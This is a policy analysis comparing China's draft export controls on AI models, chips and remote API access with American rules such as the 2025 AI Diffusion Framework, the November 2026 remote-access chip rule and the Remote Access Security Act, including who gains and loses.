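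For almost two years, American companies have complained that Chinese companies distill their models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. US officials have also warned that some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property protections, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026).

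These accusations come from competitors with an interest in tighter rules, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result. Still, Anthropic's report is some evidence that an API is hard to guard. Anthropic didn't sell Claude in China and its terms prohibited this use, yet Anthropic says the campaigns obtained millions of answers before it stopped them. A Chinese developer that welcomes foreign customers would find its API harder to guard, because a rival could open an ordinary account.

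Distillation also hasn't been enough for Chinese companies to overtake the American models they distil. 刘 reported that in September the top five models on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index were all foreign, with GLM-5.3 seventh and Kimi K3 ninth. Chinese companies do plenty of original research too, so nobody can say how much of their progress came from distilling American models.

For Chinese policy, the problem is now that foreign companies could distil Chinese models. A foreign company has little reason to distil Kimi K3 through an API when it can download the weights. But it could distil a closed model such as Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and the API exemption contains no condition against this. Selling access keeps training methods and engineers in China, but it protects a closed model's abilities much less well, particularly if the developer doesn't watch for customers who send a suspicious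 number of queries.

That may be enough for Beijing if its main worry is another Manus, because selling API access abroad does not move a team to California.

### Who gains and who loses?

Alibaba probably gains more than any other Chinese company. It has chips, foreign data centres and existing cloud customers, and it may get automatic licences to run restricted models on its own servers abroad. A smaller rival that wants to run a closed model near its foreign customers has to either build data centres, which it can't afford, or put the weights on another company's servers, where it can't count on an automatic licence. ByteDance has similar advantages to Alibaba, if it can spare the computing power.

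American cloud companies gain from every published model, since they can host it and keep most of the revenue. They would lose out on closed Chinese models, because a developer would need an ordinary licence to give them one. This has little effect on them at present, because several of the most popular Chinese models are open.

Start-ups whose founders hope to sell to a foreign company lose the most. A buyer like Meta would have to expect registration, a possible licence and an investment review, and would pay less or look elsewhere. Founders can still raise money at home. Z.ai and MiniMax are already listed, and China Money Network reports that DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai at a valuation of $74 billion. But Rhodium Group found that Chinese AI companies rely heavily on share sales and bank loans, and it thinks their expansion probably depends on the stock market. With fewer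 foreign buyers, start-ups would have fewer alternatives if the stock market fell.

Public weights matter a great deal to foreign companies that need a model in-house. Harvey can keep training its copy of Kimi K3 whatever the ministries decide. A company that wanted ERNIE 5.0 on its own servers would have to wait for Baidu to get a licence, which might be refused. If Fedasiuk is right and the best models stop being downloadable, companies like Harvey would keep their old copies but fall behind competitors that use newer models through an API.

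Foreign users who rely on access face a different risk, that someone may switch it off. The clearest example so far is the American order in June that led Anthropic to shut down its two strongest models for everyone. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the order was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. The order ended after 18 days, but 王智远 reports that the US Commerce Department kept the power to do the same again. 潮芯 reports that the founder of Bullhound Capital, a European investment firm, said Europe worried most about China two years ago and now worries more about the United States.

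Chinese developers have gained customers from that worry, and they could lose them in the same way. A bank in Kuala Lumpur that moves from an American API to one in Hangzhou could still lose the service through a single government order. If the model is open, the bank can keep a copy of the weights and arrange for a local cloud company to run them in an emergency, which costs little until it is needed. It can't prepare a backup copy of a closed model without the ordinary licence that it chose the API to avoid. Its best protection is then a second supplier in another country and regular tests that its loan system works with both.

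## How do American export rules treat the same distinction?

China's commerce ministry says its controls follow international practice. The United States is a useful test of that claim because its export officials have written rules on both model weights and remote access to computing. For years they drew the line between access and transfer almost exactly where the ministry draws it now, but they have recently begun to control some remote access. Their only general control on model weights never took practical effect, and they deleted it about five weeks after China published its draft.

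### The American control on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Most of the Framework dealt with chips, but it also created a control on the weights of advanced closed models.

The new entry, 4E091, covered any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. China's draft uses the same compute threshold but adds tests of size and ranking, so it covers more models. It would restrict a closed sparse model with 2.1 trillion parameters and 1.2 × 10²⁵ training operations, but that model would have fallen far below the American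 threshold.

The licence requirement applied worldwide, with easier terms for companies from a group of allied countries. Everyone else faced a presumption of denial, according to *The Parting Blow*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. If a developer in Seattle had wanted to install its best closed model at the bank in Kuala Lumpur, the bureau would probably have refused, because Malaysia was not in the allied group. A Chinese developer making the same sale under the draft would face a long wait, but no stated presumption of denial.

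The Framework did not control published weights, because American export regulations as a whole do not apply to published software and technology. It also dealt with a problem that China's draft leaves open, which is how to treat a new model that a developer makes by retraining a published one. ArentFox Schiff explains that the new model stayed outside the control unless the extra training exceeded the higher of two figures:

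- 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations
- 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model

If the best open model had taken 8 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of that would be 2 × 10²⁵, so the first figure would apply. The second applies once the best open model exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

Either figure allows far more computation than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Suppose the Hangzhou developer publishes its model, which uses 50 billion parameters for each token, and then retrains it on the bank's 20,000 loan decisions. At 750 tokens per decision, the retraining takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than a five-millionth of the American allowance, and the Chinese draft has no such allowance.

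The Framework's regulatory text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, also warned cloud companies that a customer from outside the allied group might train a controlled model on their machines and take the weights abroad. The cloud company could then be aiding a violation, and it was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. China's draft puts the duty on exporters, and none of the reported provisions gives cloud companies a similar duty to ask.

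### What happened to the Framework

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the Framework. The announcement only began the process, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025). The bureau planned to publish a formal notice and a replacement, but gave no date for the replacement.

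The formal step took 18 months. In February 2026 the White House office that reviews regulations received a rule to replace parts of the Framework, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Months later, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reported in a mid-year review that the Framework was still in the regulations but the bureau was not enforcing it.

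The bureau finally repealed most of it in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The repeal removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). American regulations therefore no longer have an entry specifically for model weights. Other rules, such as sanctions on particular buyers, can still block a transfer.

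The ministry can cite an American precedent for controlling exports of model weights, but not current practice. If the draft takes effect unchanged, a developer in Hangzhou will need a licence to send a large closed model to Kuala Lumpur, while a developer in Seattle probably won't need one.

### Using hardware and software from abroad

The ministry's answer on APIs has a much firmer precedent. In January 2009 the bureau advised that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. It also took the view that a company did not export software by hosting it on an American server for foreigners to use, as long as they could not download it and the company did not give them code, a licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)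 describes this history.

Under those opinions, the bank in Kuala Lumpur could send its loan files to a model in Seattle without the model counting as an export, just as it could with a model in Hangzhou under the ministry's test. Officials in both countries drew this distinction by interpreting the word "export", and they can change their interpretation.

For example, the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a company to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online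 shops use.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, 760 of them would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Two dozen H200s could hold a copy of the Hangzhou model, using only about 3% of the limit. The rule therefore makes it hard for a Chinese lab to train a leading model on rented American chips, but leaves it enough chips to serve a few foreign banks.

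A data centre that already has the chips may also need a licence if it later starts providing that much computing to Chinese companies. Centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The bureau is still formally controlling chips, but these centres need a licence because of whom they serve, which is very close to controlling access. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements open to dispute.

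Renting chips is a different kind of access from the one China would exempt. A Chinese lab that rents chips can build its own model on them, while a bank that uses an API only gets answers. Ordinary API use seems unaffected by the American rule. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access to computing power, and answering questions takes computing power, but a customer would have to keep hundreds of chips busy to reach the limit.

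The US government has restricted access to models themselves at least once. The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for 18 days in June 2026 restricted who could use them, and it applied even if no weights left the country. This suggests that American controls can cover access as well as transfers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill considered by the U.S. Congress, would add remote access to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is, if the Commerce Secretary has found that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

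The bill would let the Commerce Department write rules requiring new licences, but would not itself require any. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval. Supporters have mostly talked about rented chips, but the bill's term "item" is broader. If the Secretary decided that foreign use of a particular closed model was a serious risk, the department could require a licence for API access to it, even if the weights never left the United States. China's draft creates no such power over restricted models.

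The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. Senator David McCormick had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The House bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, and there is no sign of a Senate vote since. The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The November rule may have made the bill seem less urgent, because it covers the rented chips that most worried the bill's supporters.

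A narrower proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Two House members introduced it in June, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

### The two systems compared

| | China's draft | US Framework (2025, never enforced) | US rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Licence above the thresholds; ban if trained on core data | Licence above 10²⁶ operations | No entry of their own |
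| Training know-how | Probably covered as "core technology" | Not in the weights entry | No entry for model training; chip technology controlled |
| Chips | Licence for designs; finished chips free | Licence for advanced chips worldwide | Licence depends on destination, owner and use |
| Remote access | Outside the controls for restricted models, according to the ministry | Not an export under the older opinions | Mostly free; large-scale computing for Chinese companies controlled through chips |
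| Published weights | Excluded once public; automatic licence to publish | Excluded | Outside the regulations |
| Destinations | None named in the reported AI entries | Allied countries favoured | Named countries and groups |
| Who decides | Commerce and science ministries | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, under White House and Treasury direction |

Both countries mostly control what they are afraid of losing. American companies have the best chips, so American rules cover which data centre a chip goes to and who uses it there. China would let its companies sell finished chips freely but control chip designs, AI agents and the methods behind its largest models.

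People also carry know-how across borders, and American law is stricter about this in one respect. It treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A French engineer who reads controlled chip designs in California could therefore need a licence, while one who reads training code in Hangzhou probably doesn't.

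The American and Chinese rules would have nearly the same effect on published weights. An American developer doesn't have to apply to anyone under the export rules before publishing a model, whereas a Chinese developer would need an automatic licence for a restricted one. An American licensing requirement for publication could also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections anyway. Chinese developers have no comparable argument against the commerce ministry.

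Neither country's export controls can do much once a model's weights are public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The November rule targets one of these, the supply of chips.

It is less clear who decides in Washington than the table suggests. The Commerce Department issues the licences, but according to its own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) The American rule took effect before the public could comment, and comments are open until 19 January. China's ministries took comments on the licences and bans first, but imposed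 the registration duty at once.

### Does only Washington sort countries?

Chinese state-linked commentary says the two systems differ in principle, because China controls acts of export by technical criteria while Washington classifies countries. The description of Washington is largely accurate. The Framework favoured allies, and the November rule now requires a licence for advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so neighbouring data centres in Johor can face different rules depending on who owns them.

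But American rules use technical criteria as well. A chip has to meet a performance threshold before its destination matters, and the entry for model weights applied only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its licensing policy for China, but only for chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. Those chips, which include the H200, moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

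The description of China is accurate for the reported AI entries, which set technical tests and don't name a country. It is less accurate for the easier terms that the ministry promises to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. If two neighbouring governments wanted the same Chinese model for the same training programme, and only one was a member, that one could expect more help with the export. This sorts countries by membership, even if membership is open and the purpose is generous. It is much milder than the American version, though, because non-members miss out on the easier terms but can still apply for an ordinary licence.

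China has also singled out countries under its separate dual-use regime. In December 2024 the commerce ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, though it later suspended the ban.

The ordinary licence also lets Chinese officials treat countries differently without publishing a list. That could be worse for exporters than the American approach, which lets a chip seller look up whether exports to Malaysia need a licence. The Hangzhou developer may not learn how Chinese officials regard a customer's country until they decide on its application.
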